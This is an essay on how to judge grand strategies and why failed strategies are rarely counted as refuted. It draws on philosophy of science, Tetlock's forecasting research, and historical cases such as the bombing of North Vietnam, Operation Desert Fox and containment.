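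Instead of a grand strategy, Edelstein and Krebs recommended pragmatism: dealing with each problem on its own terms, experimenting, and tolerating small failures. Brands and Porter replied in *Why Grand Strategy Still Matters in a World of Chaos*, published in *The National Interest*, that this was itself a grand strategy. Edelstein and Krebs wanted a more restrained foreign policy that avoided "peripheral" interventions, but identifying those requires first deciding what is central. Governments also have to order some weapons decades before using them, so they need a view of what the weapons will be for. In a letter to *Foreign Affairs*, Debra Decker accepted that costs and threats are hard to estimate, but noted that companies and state governments face similar difficulties and still find planning valuable.

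The two sides also disagree about why American policy has been broadly consistent since 1945. Edelstein and Krebs attribute the consistency to lasting conditions, such as the country's wealth and liberal political culture, and regard talk of a deliberate strategy as mostly rationalisation after the fact. Brands and Porter reply that the United States was also powerful and liberal in 1919, yet it withdrew from European affairs. They argue that it stayed after 1945 because its leaders had learned from the earlier mistake and made a different choice.

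This is a better argument than praising a strategist for a success, because it gives a case where the supposed cause was present and the effect was absent. It shows that power and liberalism were not sufficient, but not that strategic ideas made the difference, since by the late 1940s the United States also faced a Soviet army in the middle of Europe. Brands and Porter make a weaker case about Franklin Roosevelt, whom they credit with winning the Second World War with a fraction of the losses that others suffered. Roosevelt did stick to a few principles, including defeating Germany first. But two oceans protected his country, and the Soviet Union did most of the fighting on land against Germany.

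### A plan or a way of thinking

Betts returned to the subject in a 2019 article in *The Washington Quarterly* and a handbook chapter, *Is Grand Strategy an Illusion?* (Betts, 2021). In *What Makes Strategy Grand?* (White, 2020), an interview about the article, he described foreign policy as a country's wishes and grand strategy as "the idea for how you make them come true". A government should in principle achieve its wishes at the lowest cost, but he said officials often guess what the cost will be.

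Betts's case against grand strategy now rests heavily on the limits democracy places on leaders. Bennett (2025), in *New writings on grand strategy*, summarises the chapter's argument that leaders must put domestic issues first, that they leave office too soon for long-term plans, and that the separation of powers produces deadlock. Daily crises take up their remaining time. Betts told White that Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger succeeded partly by going around the normal process. This example supports Betts's view of the process, but it also means grand strategy was possible for leaders willing to take the risk.

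Nichols and Preston (2020), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on American grand strategy, report Betts's view that grand strategy is a "voguish concept" that amounts to less than it seems. He thinks its defenders protect it by redefining it. When critics show that governments do not follow long-term plans, the defenders say that grand strategy was never a plan, only a flexible process. Recordati (2020), in *Towards an Epistemology of Grand Strategy*, argues that it is the critics who rely on a convenient definition. They define grand strategy as a rigid blueprint, which few historians or military theorists ever had in mind, and then show that nobody has one. His counterexample is Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who unified Germany and described his own statecraft as continuous gambling.

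Brands does define grand strategy broadly, as the theory or logic that connects a country's highest interests to its daily dealings with the world. He and Porter compare it to jazz, in which musicians improvise in a shared key. He admits that it is very hard to do well, and quotes President Clinton's view that scholars and memoirists mostly impose coherence afterwards. But he thinks a government needs such a logic because it never has enough money, troops or time for every problem, and because a crisis may leave only hours to decide. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly answers critics who argued that grand strategy works best on "predictable terrain" by pointing out that the world has rarely been predictable.

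Recordati is right that improvising does not disqualify someone as a strategist. But the broad definition makes a strategy harder to test, because a guiding logic can fit many different results, while a plan predicts particular ones. To be testable, a guiding logic has to rule something out, as Roosevelt's "Germany first" ruled out giving priority to the war against Japan.

Whether Harry Truman's presidency counts as a case of grand strategy depends on how the term is defined. Brands treats it as a leading American example, while conceding that it was messy. In early 1947 the administration was cutting military spending as it took on new commitments, and a senior official later recalled being "spread from hell to breakfast". A coherent approach emerged only gradually. The political scientist Ionut Popescu classified the same presidency as mainly *emergent* strategy, in which leaders adapt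 as they learn, and used it to argue that presidents do better without a grand design. Kirss (2018), in *Does Grand Strategy Matter?*, doubts that Popescu's cases can settle whether they do. It is often unclear whether a policy succeeded, other causes may explain the result, and nobody knows what Truman would have done differently if he had followed a more deliberate strategy.

George W. Bush's presidency allows a somewhat closer comparison, because many of the same people planned several projects in different ways. Nichols and Preston describe the planning for the invasion of Iraq in 2002 and 2003 as haphazard, with vast aims and little idea of how to achieve them. The administration planned much more carefully in late 2006, and in January 2007 it began the resulting deployment of 30,000 extra troops. The deployment stabilised the war but did not bring within reach the original goals, such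 as a democratic Iraq that would be a model for the region. Better planning seems to have improved what the army could control but hardly changed the larger political result, although the planners of 2006 also started from a far worse position.

In 2002 the administration also planned PEPFAR, an ambitious programme against AIDS in Africa, which Nichols and Preston think may prove to be Bush's most enduring strategic achievement. Doctors already knew that antiretroviral drugs kept patients alive, so PEPFAR's central mechanism had been tested before the strategy began. Nobody had comparable evidence that an invading army could turn Iraq into a model democracy.

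## Why a failed strategy is rarely counted as refuted

When the invasion of Iraq did not produce a model democracy, its supporters could blame the shortage of troops or the decision to disband the Iraqi army, and still defend the idea behind the invasion. They may have been right. But a strategy's defenders can nearly always find an explanation of this kind, whether or not the strategy was sound.

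### The Duhem-Quine problem

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that physicists never test a theory on its own, because they also rely on assumptions about their instruments, the surroundings and other theories. If a prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone can't show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the problem to everything people claim to know.

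The philosopher of science Gillies writes the argument out for Newton's theory. It has the same form for a strategy:

*If the strategy is sound, people carry it out properly, and the conditions it depends on hold, then the outcome will follow. The outcome did not follow. So at least one of the three assumptions is false.*

Gillies illustrates the problem with the discovery of Neptune. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated using Newton's theory. Either the theory was wrong or another assumption was, such as the belief that astronomers knew of all the planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier separately worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

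Mercury's orbit also deviated slightly, so Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain it. Nobody ever found Vulcan. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity, so this time the error was in Newton's theory. Le Verrier had much the same reasons for proposing each planet.

### Popper's rule and Lakatos's test

Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, accepted that people can always rescue a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption. He proposed a rule that scientists may make such a change only if it makes the theory easier to refute. They may not add an *ad hoc* assumption, one whose only purpose is to explain away the failure. Popper's political example was Marxism. He thought Marx's predictions about the coming revolution had been testable and had turned out false, and that Marx's followers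 then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, thought that scientists were often right to keep a theory after a contrary result. He described them as protecting a "hard core" of central ideas and adjusting the assumptions around it. He judged a series of adjustments *progressive* if it predicted new facts and some of those predictions came true, and *degenerating* if each adjustment only accounted for results already known. Neptune was a new fact that was predicted and then confirmed. Vulcan would have been another, so proposing it was reasonable, but the prediction failed.

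Suppose a government imposes sanctions to bring a rival to the negotiating table, and after two years the rival still refuses to talk. Officials blame smuggling through a neighbouring country. Under Popper's rule, they can keep the strategy if they commit to a prediction about what will happen once the neighbour closes its border. They might predict that the rival's imports will fall within three months and that talks will begin within a year. If imports fall and no talks follow, they can't blame smuggling again.

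Lakatos's test is less useful for deciding when to give up. He set no time limit, because a degenerating line of research can recover. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that without a limit the test gives no reason to abandon anything. A scientist can perhaps accept that, but a government has to decide whether to pay for another year of the policy.

### Dividing the blame

Philosophers have also used probability to work out how much a failure should count against each assumption. Sober (2004) lists several such treatments, beginning with one by Jon Dorling in 1979.

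Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its strategy is sound and, independently, a 60 per cent chance that its officials will carry it out properly. If the strategy is sound and properly carried out, the chance of success is 80 per cent. Otherwise it is 20 per cent, because a flawed attempt can still succeed by luck. The table shows how many failures to expect in 1,000 such attempts, and how many to expect if inspectors had checked the execution beforehand and were 95 per cent sure of it.

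| | Execution 60% likely to be sound | Execution 95% likely to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound strategy, sound execution | 60 failures in 300 | 95 failures in 475 |
| Sound strategy, poor execution | 160 in 200 | 20 in 25 |
| Unsound strategy, sound execution | 240 in 300 | 380 in 475 |
| Unsound strategy, poor execution | 160 in 200 | 20 in 25 |
| All failures | 620 | 515 |
| Failures with a sound strategy | 220 (35%) | 115 (22%) |

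Without a check on execution, a failure should lower the government's confidence in its strategy from 50 to only 35 per cent. Its confidence in the execution should also fall, from 60 to 48 per cent, because either could have caused the failure. With the check, confidence in the strategy should fall to 22 per cent. The government would need two failures with doubtful execution to learn roughly as much as it could from one with checked execution.

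Inspectors can do the checking after the failure, but only if knowing the result does not influence them. Almost every large operation includes some mistakes, and people who know an operation failed are likely to find its mistakes and think them important.

### Tetlock's experts and their excuses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how people react when their political predictions fail. In his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), he described watching political advisers explain away their mistakes about the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous fool, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Neither side seemed to learn much from what happened.

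Tetlock therefore spent almost twenty years collecting predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of the book, Collins explains that experts used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or higher. Tetlock chose questions whose answers anyone could later look up. He told Van Nuys (2005), in *Social Psychologist Dr. Philip Tetlock on the Predictive Errors of Political Experts*, that he would not ask where events in Poland were heading, but might ask how large its armed forces would be.

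Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, give the total as about 28,000 predictions. Marginal Revolution's *Don't trust expert predictions* (2005) gives 82,361, probably because that figure counts each of the three ratings separately. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts were about as accurate outside their field as inside it. When they were 90 per cent confident, they were right about 65 to 70 per cent of the time.

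More recent evidence suggests that officials have a similar problem. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 national security officials, most of them from NATO countries and their partners. Statements that they rated 90 per cent likely were true only 58 per cent of the time. However, these were quick survey answers, and an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident.

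Many of Tetlock's experts did not accept that they had been wrong. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, lists seven defences they used. Three were that the test was unfair, that politics is hopelessly unpredictable, and that they had just been unlucky. The other four each changed a different part of the original claim.

| Defence | What the expert changes | What would support it |
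|---|---|---|
| "I was nearly right" | The outcome, from what happened to what almost happened | Records of how close it came, such as a vote lost by a handful |
| "I was right, but early" | The deadline | Signs that the causes are still at work, and a new date |
| "An outside shock upset things" | The conditions | Evidence that events were on course until the shock |
| "It was the better mistake to make" | The standard, from accuracy to prudence | A statement made beforehand about which error would be worse |

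The defence that a prediction was wrong only about timing is especially hard to answer, because some such predictions do come true. Experts who had predicted that Canada would break up could say that it soon would. Tetlock himself gave the example of people who had expected the Dow Jones share index to reach 36,000. It did so in 2021, but a well-known 1999 book had expected it within three to five years, and anyone who had borrowed money on that basis would have gone bankrupt waiting. *AI 2027* raises the same difficulty when its authors grade it by the pace of events and move the later events back.

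Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds. He divided them into *hedgehogs*, who applied one big theory to everything, and *foxes*, who combined many smaller ideas and were less sure of themselves. He used the odds each expert had stated beforehand to calculate how much a result should have changed their beliefs. According to LeCompte, when hedgehogs were wrong, they made only 19 per cent of the required change, while foxes made 59 per cent. When hedgehogs were right, they made 80 per cent of it, and foxes 60 per cent. In the example of the government's strategy, where a failure should lower confidence from 50 to 35 per cent, a typical hedgehog would lower it only to 47 per cent and a typical fox to 41.

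Hedgehogs made bolder predictions than foxes, so they might have had better excuses for being wrong. Tetlock tested this by giving partial credit for near misses. This raised the hedgehogs' scores, but they matched the foxes' only if the credit was implausibly large. Experts were also reluctant to accept the near-miss defence from their rivals.

Most of these predictions were about events the experts could not influence, so the study is better evidence of how people defend theories than of how governments judge their own strategies. Officials whose careers depend on a policy have even stronger reasons to defend it.

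### Aims that any result can meet

Some strategies are worded so that no result could count against them. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives a typical example: "All else equal, if we go down path x, this outcome might happen." Outside a laboratory, all else is never equal, and people use "might" for probabilities from about 10 to 90 per cent.

A military aim can have the same fault. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four nights in Operation Desert Fox, after Iraq had obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors. The goals, as listed in the Pentagon's overview, *Operation Desert Fox*, were to "degrade" Saddam Hussein's ability to make and use weapons of mass destruction, to "diminish" his ability to attack his neighbours, and to "demonstrate" the consequences of breaking international obligations. The Pentagon did not specify how much degrading would be enough.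 On 19 December the defence secretary, William Cohen, announced success in almost the same words: "We've degraded Saddam Hussein's ability to deliver chemical and biological weapons" (DVIDS, *Four Nights; 100 Targets*, 1998). The Carnegie Endowment (1999) complained that destroying a single tank or aeroplane would have been enough to declare success in weakening Iraq's conventional forces.

The attack was far larger than that. The Arms Control Association counts about 415 cruise missiles and 650 aircraft sorties against more than 100 targets, 85 per cent of which were damaged. But these figures are evidence of how well the strategy was carried out. Judging the strategy itself would require knowing how much longer Iraq would now take to build a usable weapon. That was very hard to find out after the bombing, because the inspectors had left and did not return until late 2002, and according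 to the Council on Foreign Relations, the CIA had no sources on Iraq's weapons programmes after 1998.

Conversino (2005) explains in *Operation DESERT FOX* that outsiders learned only after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had apparently mothballed its programmes in the mid to late 1990s. If it had done so before the strikes, the bombs may have destroyed useful equipment without stopping any active work. Cohen's statement could be true either way. His wording was partly excusable, because he could not honestly promise to destroy weapons that nobody could find. Just after the strikes, he and other officials estimated that the bombing had set Iraq's missile programme back by at least a year. That claim was more precise, but because they made it afterwards, it was not a target the operation could have missed.

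The Washington Institute's *Air Power Against Iraq* argues that the operation also had aims that officials never acknowledged, including weakening Saddam's hold on power. He stayed in power for more than four years afterward, but the government did not have to count his survival as a failure because it had not stated this aim.

Deterrence theory, at least in its weak form, is unfalsifiable for a different reason. The weak form is that a threat of punishment prevents an attack if the opponent believes the threat and expects the punishment to outweigh the gain. The theory's supporters can credit the threat if no attack comes, and otherwise conclude that the opponent doubted the threat or wanted the prize too much. They can't observe what the opponent believed, so they infer it from the attack, which makes the theory fit either outcome.

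Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons. A supporter of deterrence theory can reply that nobody expected Britain to use them over a few remote islands. That is probably true, but it helps to test the theory only if the supporter can also specify, before the next crisis, which territories a nuclear threat protects. A stronger version of the theory might predict that countries with allied troops on their soil suffer fewer attacks than similar countries with only a written promise of help. A researcher could check that without knowing what any leader was thinking.

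### When the execution really was at fault

Blaming the execution is not necessarily dishonest. From December 1941, American submarines tried to cut off Japan's supplies by sinking merchant ships, with disappointing results at first. Captains reported that torpedoes passed beneath ships or hit them without exploding. The navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, suspected that the captains were missing their targets.

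In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Western Australia. The holes were about eleven feet deeper than they should have been. Further tests found faults in the triggers, and the navy had corrected the main faults by the end of 1943. Submarines eventually sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost in the war. If the navy had judged the strategy by its first year and a half, it might have given up one of the most effective parts of its campaign.

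British doctors once gave up a sound idea about scurvy. Lemon juice had almost eliminated the disease from the Royal Navy by the early nineteenth century. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. When scurvy returned on polar expeditions, many doctors concluded that citrus juice did not prevent it and blamed tainted meat. They did not know that an auxiliary assumption, that limes were as good as lemons, was false.

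The government in the numerical example could make the same mistake. After the failure, it should be only 35 per cent confident in its strategy. But if it can now raise the chance of proper execution from 60 to 95 per cent, a second attempt has a 40 per cent chance of success, compared with 38 per cent for the first. Trying again would be reasonable unless there was a better alternative, even though the government should believe in the strategy less than before.

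### Telling honest revision from rescue

Lockwood and the experts who kept postponing their predicted date for the break-up of Canada both blamed something other than their original idea. Several differences between the two cases can help readers judge others.

- **Separate evidence.** Lockwood measured the holes in a net, and could have done so whether or not the submarines were sinking ships. Someone who concludes that Argentina disbelieved Britain's threat because it attacked has no evidence apart from the failure itself. An excuse is also more credible if the planners named the assumption in advance and arranged to check it.

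- **A new prediction.** Lockwood's explanation implied that repaired torpedoes would sink more ships, which could have turned out false. "Canada will break up eventually" never can. A revised strategy should predict something the old one did not, by a stated date.

- **The same standard for successes and rivals.** A planner who puts a failure down to bad luck should also ask whether earlier successes were good luck, and should accept the same excuse from an opponent.

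- **A cost to the planner's confidence.** Even a good excuse should usually leave people less sure of the strategy, as in the fall from 50 to 35 per cent. If officials revise the plan after every failure and remain as confident as ever, they are probably protecting it.

A revision can pass on some of these points and fail on others, which is partly why people disagree about the changes AI developers have made to their safety policies. Gardner and Tetlock suggest that advocates on both sides of a policy debate should say in advance what results they expect, what evidence would settle the matter, and when they would agree to say "I was wrong". They admit that finding a referee both sides trust would be enormously difficult. Planners can do part of this without a referee by deciding at the start how many revisions they will allow and how long each has to produce a result. That would add the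 time limit that Lakatos's test lacks, although any limit strict enough to end bad strategies will occasionally end a good one.

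## Evidence from single historical cases

Governments try most strategies only once, and a single result usually has several possible explanations. Fearon (1991) explains the difficulty in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* using *degrees of freedom*, the number of cases minus the number of possible causes minus one. Statisticians need enough degrees of freedom to estimate a cause's effect, but a study of one war and one suspected cause has −1. Fearon argues that a researcher can then either find other real cases to compare or imagine the same case without the suspected cause and argue about what would have happened.

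But one case can supply many observations. A strategy predicts a series of steps as well as a final outcome, and researchers can look for evidence that each step happened.

### Hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists call this method *process tracing*. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates it with a Sherlock Holmes story. A racehorse has vanished, its trainer is dead, and the police suspect an outsider. Holmes notices that someone drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in his curry. Only a member of the trainer's household could have arranged for curry that night.

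The theory that the outsider did it fails a *hoop test*, which a claim must pass to survive, though passing doesn't prove it. The same curry is a *smoking gun* for the theory that the plot began in the household. A smoking gun strongly supports a claim when found, but its absence weakens the claim only a little. The two tests differ in how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The table uses made-up figures for an investigator who starts out 50 per cent confident.

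| | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if the evidence turns up | Confidence if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

These chances depend on what the investigator already believes. Collier treats the surgical knife the dead trainer had with him as a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if having such a knife was extraordinarily odd, and as a weak clue if it was only somewhat unusual. Historians who disagree about what was normal for a government may also disagree about how strong the same memo is as evidence.

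### Rules for imagining the alternative

Even a complete record of the steps does not show what would have happened without the action. Fearon's main rule for answering that question is *cotenability*, which requires the imagined change to be compatible with everything the argument holds fixed. His example is the theory that European leaders' faith in attacking first helped cause the First World War. Stephen Van Evera reasoned that leaders who understood the strength of defence would have mobilised more slowly in July 1914, leaving time to settle the crisis. Scott Sagan replied that armies prepared only for defence could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might have led to other wars. If Sagan is right, changing the leaders' beliefs would also have changed other conditions that the argument holds fixed.

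Fearon expects a different policy decision to meet this rule more easily than something as large as the absence of nationalism. In *Blame It on the Blob?*, Gavin (2020) suggests a suitably small change, swapping President Johnson with his vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, in 1965. Humphrey had advised Johnson that February not to escalate in Vietnam, so we can imagine him showing restraint as president without changing much else.

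Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out a fuller list of rules in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). A good counterfactual specifies what changes and what result follows, and its steps are cotenable, meaning they could all be true together. It changes as little of the historical record as possible and agrees with well-established theories and statistical patterns. Its reasoning should also predict something that people can check in the real world. This last rule is the most useful for judging strategies, because a story that nobody could test can meet all the others. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, thinks people exaggerate the gap between factual and counterfactual arguments, since both depend on assumptions, logic and the available evidence.

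Using counterfactuals requires some discipline because they are so convenient. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that leaders defend their policies by claiming that any other choice would have led to disaster.

### The bombing of North Vietnam, 1965–68

In early 1964 Walt Rostow, who headed policy planning at the State Department, proposed threatening North Vietnam's factories. He thought the threat would make its leader, Ho Chi Minh, rein in the Viet Cong, the Communist guerrillas in South Vietnam. Ford, in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, quotes Rostow's reason, that Ho "has an industrial complex to protect". President Johnson's policy of *graduated pressure* relied on similar reasoning. American aircraft would hit a few targets and then more, and the government in Hanoi would give in to save the rest. In the four-part form:

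*If the United States bombs North Vietnam with steadily increasing force (X), then Hanoi will call off the war in the South (Y), because its leaders would rather save their remaining industry than go on fighting (M), provided that the Viet Cong depend on Hanoi and no ally makes good the damage (C).*

Robert Biles examined the results in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a staff study based on the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. The first step happened. By January 1969 American officials put North Vietnam's material losses at $770 million and estimated that the bombing had killed about 52,000 civilians. But China, the Soviet Union and other allies had sent $3 billion in aid, so one of the conditions had failed.

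The mechanism in Rostow's theory also failed a hoop test, at the step between the damage and Hanoi's decision. If Hanoi's leaders had valued their factories more than the war, they should have cut back the war as the damage mounted. Instead, they postponed their plans for economic development, abandoned most of the bombed plants, and sent more troops south. According to estimates in *Trial by Force*, a 1969 State Department study, total Communist strength in the South rose from 160,000 to about 260,000 during the first phase of the bombing.

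Some officials had hoped the bombing would make ordinary people force their leaders to give in. Morale did fall somewhat, but the CIA found that people tolerated hardship better during the bombing than after it stopped, which is nearly the opposite of what the theory predicted.

The bombing was also supposed to cut off supplies. The growth in Communist forces is weaker evidence on this point, since even more men and equipment might have gone south without the bombing. A better clue is how much of the supply route's capacity the North Vietnamese needed. Civilian analysts at the Pentagon, the CIA and the State Department thought the North Vietnamese were using less than 15 per cent of the capacity of the roads under attack. The Pentagon and CIA analysts estimated that the forces in the South needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day. If so, pilots could destroy many trucks without causing a shortage.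 The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, because they believed the North could not replace what it lost.

Hanoi did not give in, so nobody learned whether the guerrillas would have stopped fighting if it had. Two CIA officers had warned in April 1964 that the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from the South itself, so the guerrillas might have fought on even if Hanoi had given in.

### What the SIGMA games foresaw

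Officials had heard these objections before the bombing began. In March 1964 a group of intelligence officers under Robert Johnson of the State Department reviewed Rostow's plan and disputed the causal assumption that later proved wrong. They concluded that Hanoi cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about its industry, and would respond to escalation by escalating too.

The Joint Chiefs then tested the strategy in a war game, SIGMA I-64. The archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) describes three teams of about fifteen people playing over four days in April. According to Ford, who took part, the American team included firm believers in air power. By the end of the game, North Vietnam had suffered heavily but was still increasing military pressure on the South. The Americans could escalate and risk war with China, or back down and lose prestige.

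The Chiefs held another game with more senior players in September. This was probably the game that *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) describes, in which General Earle Wheeler led the North Vietnamese side. His team sent more troops south, and the game ended with the Americans still bombing and South Vietnam worse off than ever.

Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, report that the SIGMA games of 1962 to 1967 repeatedly produced similar results with different players and scenarios. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, said the April game was rigged. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the games gave too much weight to emotion and too little to rational calculation of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to the president.

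George Ball, a senior State Department official who opposed escalation, overstated what a war game can show when he asked why the government was considering an air campaign that a game had shown to be ineffective. Wheeler's team knew no more about Hanoi's intentions than other American officers did, and LeMay was right that umpires' assumptions can decide a result. But the actual war closely followed the games' forecast, so they are good evidence that the failure was foreseeable. Critics of a lost war often make that claim without a forecast recorded beforehand.

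### The defence that the bombing was too restrained

Supporters of air power blamed the restrictions. In early 1966 the CIA estimated that almost 80 per cent of North Vietnam's modern industry was still off limits, and critics said the slow escalation had given Hanoi time to adapt. This is an argument for a different strategy, in which bombers destroy the important targets quickly. It does not defend graduated pressure, because under Rostow's theory the threat got its force from the factories that were still undamaged.

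The government tested part of that strategy. In November 1965 the Joint Chiefs argued that attacking petroleum stores would do more to stop the North moving war supplies than attacking any other single set of targets. They also expected the fuel system to recover very poorly. The strikes began on 29 June 1966 and reportedly destroyed 70 per cent of the bulk storage capacity within a month. But tankers anchored offshore and unloaded into barges, workers stored the fuel in scattered drums, and supplies kept moving south. By September the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency agreed that the strikes had failed.

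The Chiefs had made a clear prediction, and it was wrong. But the petroleum strikes came after more than a year of lighter bombing, so they could not show what a sudden attack in 1965 would have done. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had wanted such an attack. He warned in April 1965, before the results were known, that the planned bombing was too modest to threaten anything vital to Hanoi, so his objection was not an excuse made afterward.

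McCone's alternative still has a cotenability problem, because anyone who imagines a sudden, massive attack has to explain why China would have stayed out. China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border, and fear of a repeat was one reason for the restraint. An intelligence panel had also judged in November 1964 that destroying North Vietnam's industry would not have a crucial effect on the daily lives of most North Vietnamese, who were farmers.

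### Punishment and denial

The political scientist Robert Pape offers a more general explanation in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He distinguishes *punishment*, which hurts civilians or the economy to pressure a government into conceding, from *denial*, which stops an enemy's military plan from working. He argues that punishment rarely makes a government give up anything important, because conventional bombs seldom do enough harm to outweigh what the government is fighting for. Nationalism makes people willing to endure a great deal, and they tend to blame the attacker more than their own leaders. Pape thinks gradual escalation works even less well, since it gives the enemy time to adjust.

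He argues that denial could not work between 1965 and 1968 either, because guerrillas needed so few supplies. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery, which need far more fuel and ammunition. American aircraft bombed the supply lines and mined the harbours, the offensive stalled, and Hanoi signed a peace agreement in January 1973. The country and the leadership were largely the same in both periods, so this is a better comparison than one between two unrelated wars.

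President Nixon had also stopped insisting that North Vietnamese troops leave the South, and Hanoi's two main allies were improving their relations with Washington. The smaller demand was easier to accept, regardless of the bombing. Pape's theory fits the difference between the two campaigns, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the change in Hanoi's way of fighting.

Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, is enough to refute the claim that a poor country's leaders will always give up a war to save their factories, but a single case cannot show how often they would. Biles himself warned against applying the result elsewhere, since North Vietnam had unusually determined leaders, rich allies and a land border with one of them. A country without those advantages might have given in. Estimating how often bombing works requires many cases, so Pape went on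 to compare 33 air campaigns.

### What the Soviet collapse shows about containment

Judging an apparent success is harder. George Kennan expected containment to lead to the break-up or mellowing of Soviet power, and the Soviet Union did break up in 1991. His theory passed a hoop test, since a thriving Soviet Union would have counted heavily against it. But several rival explanations passed the same test:

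- **Economic decline.** Central planning could not keep up with the market economies, and would have failed whatever the West did.
- **Mikhail Gorbachev's choices.** The last Soviet leader loosened censorship, allowed contested elections and declined to use force to save the Communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. Someone else might have kept the system going for decades.
- **Nationalism.** Once Moscow relaxed its control, the Baltic states, Ukraine and other republics wanted to leave.
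- **The cost of expansion.** The Soviet Union gained allies in Africa and Asia in the 1970s and invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Perhaps it was worn down by its commitments abroad, and not by Western resistance to them.

These explanations can be combined, and some are compatible with containment. The last one fits Kennan's mechanism least well, because he thought the system would suffer from being unable to expand. A smoking gun for Kennan would be records in which Soviet leaders attributed their reforms mainly to their failure to make gains against the West. Gorbachev complained about the burden of military spending, which supports a role for Western pressure, but he also complained about waste, alcoholism and poor technology.

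It is also unclear which strategy should get the credit. Gavin points out that Kennan's original version of containment had failed by the end of 1950, when the United States was close to losing in Korea and could not have stopped a Soviet march on Paris. Over the next few years, when Kennan no longer had influence, the United States almost tripled its military budget, stationed nearly 300,000 soldiers in Europe and brought West Germany into the Western alliance.

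The counterfactual is also very large, because removing containment means rewriting more than forty years of history in dozens of countries. Miller (2020), in *Evaluating Strategies*, adds that another strategy might have ended the Cold War sooner or with fewer deaths. Even strong evidence that containment worked would not rule that out.

The case for the narrower policies of the early 1950s is better because their effects came sooner and the alternatives are easier to describe. An armed West Germany inside the alliance did not threaten its neighbours, as many Europeans had feared it would. But to persuade France to accept West German rearmament, Gavin writes, American leaders paid for a French colonial war in Southeast Asia, which helped draw the United States into Vietnam. Anyone who credits containment with the peace in Europe should probably also blame it in part for the Vietnam War.

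### Good decisions and good results

Miller, who teaches at a US Air Force college, proposes six criteria for judging strategies before their results are known. A strategy should balance its goals against its methods and resources, account for what other actors want, and state its risks candidly. It should also rely on few assumptions, be clear enough to carry out, and be creative enough to adapt when circumstances change. Miller drew the list from business writing and his own teaching, not from a count of which strategies had succeeded, so it is more useful for finding faults than for predicting results.

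By these criteria, graduated pressure was already a poor strategy in 1964, before the bombing it called for had begun. It depended on one large assumption about what Hanoi wanted, and the US government's own analysts had rejected that assumption in writing.

The officials' best defence is that they had nothing better. Robert Johnson later conceded that his group could not suggest another strategy likely to prevent a Communist victory, and a strategy that will probably fail can still be reasonable if every alternative is worse. How much worse the alternatives were depended on the stakes. In March 1964 the government had adopted the view that losing South Vietnam would probably bring most of Southeast Asia under Communist control or influence. The president did not ask the CIA's Board of National Estimates about this until June, and the board answered that probably no other country in the region,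 except perhaps Cambodia, would fall quickly. So the officials had good reasons at the time to doubt both the mechanism and the stakes.

A whole grand strategy is much harder to judge this way, as the dispute between Gavin and Stephen Walt shows. Walt, a Harvard professor, argued in *The Hell of Good Intentions* (2018) that liberal hegemony had given the United States "a dismal record" since the Cold War. He blamed a self-interested foreign policy establishment, often called "the blob". He recommended *offshore balancing*, in which American forces come home and regional powers check one another.

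Gavin replies that Walt is judging with hindsight. In the early 1990s people feared a war between great powers in Europe, a dangerous Germany and the rapid spread of nuclear weapons, and none of these had happened by 2020. Gavin also imagines the same decades under offshore balancing, with Germany and Japan seeking nuclear weapons and China free to take Taiwan. He concedes that American policy in the Middle East failed badly.

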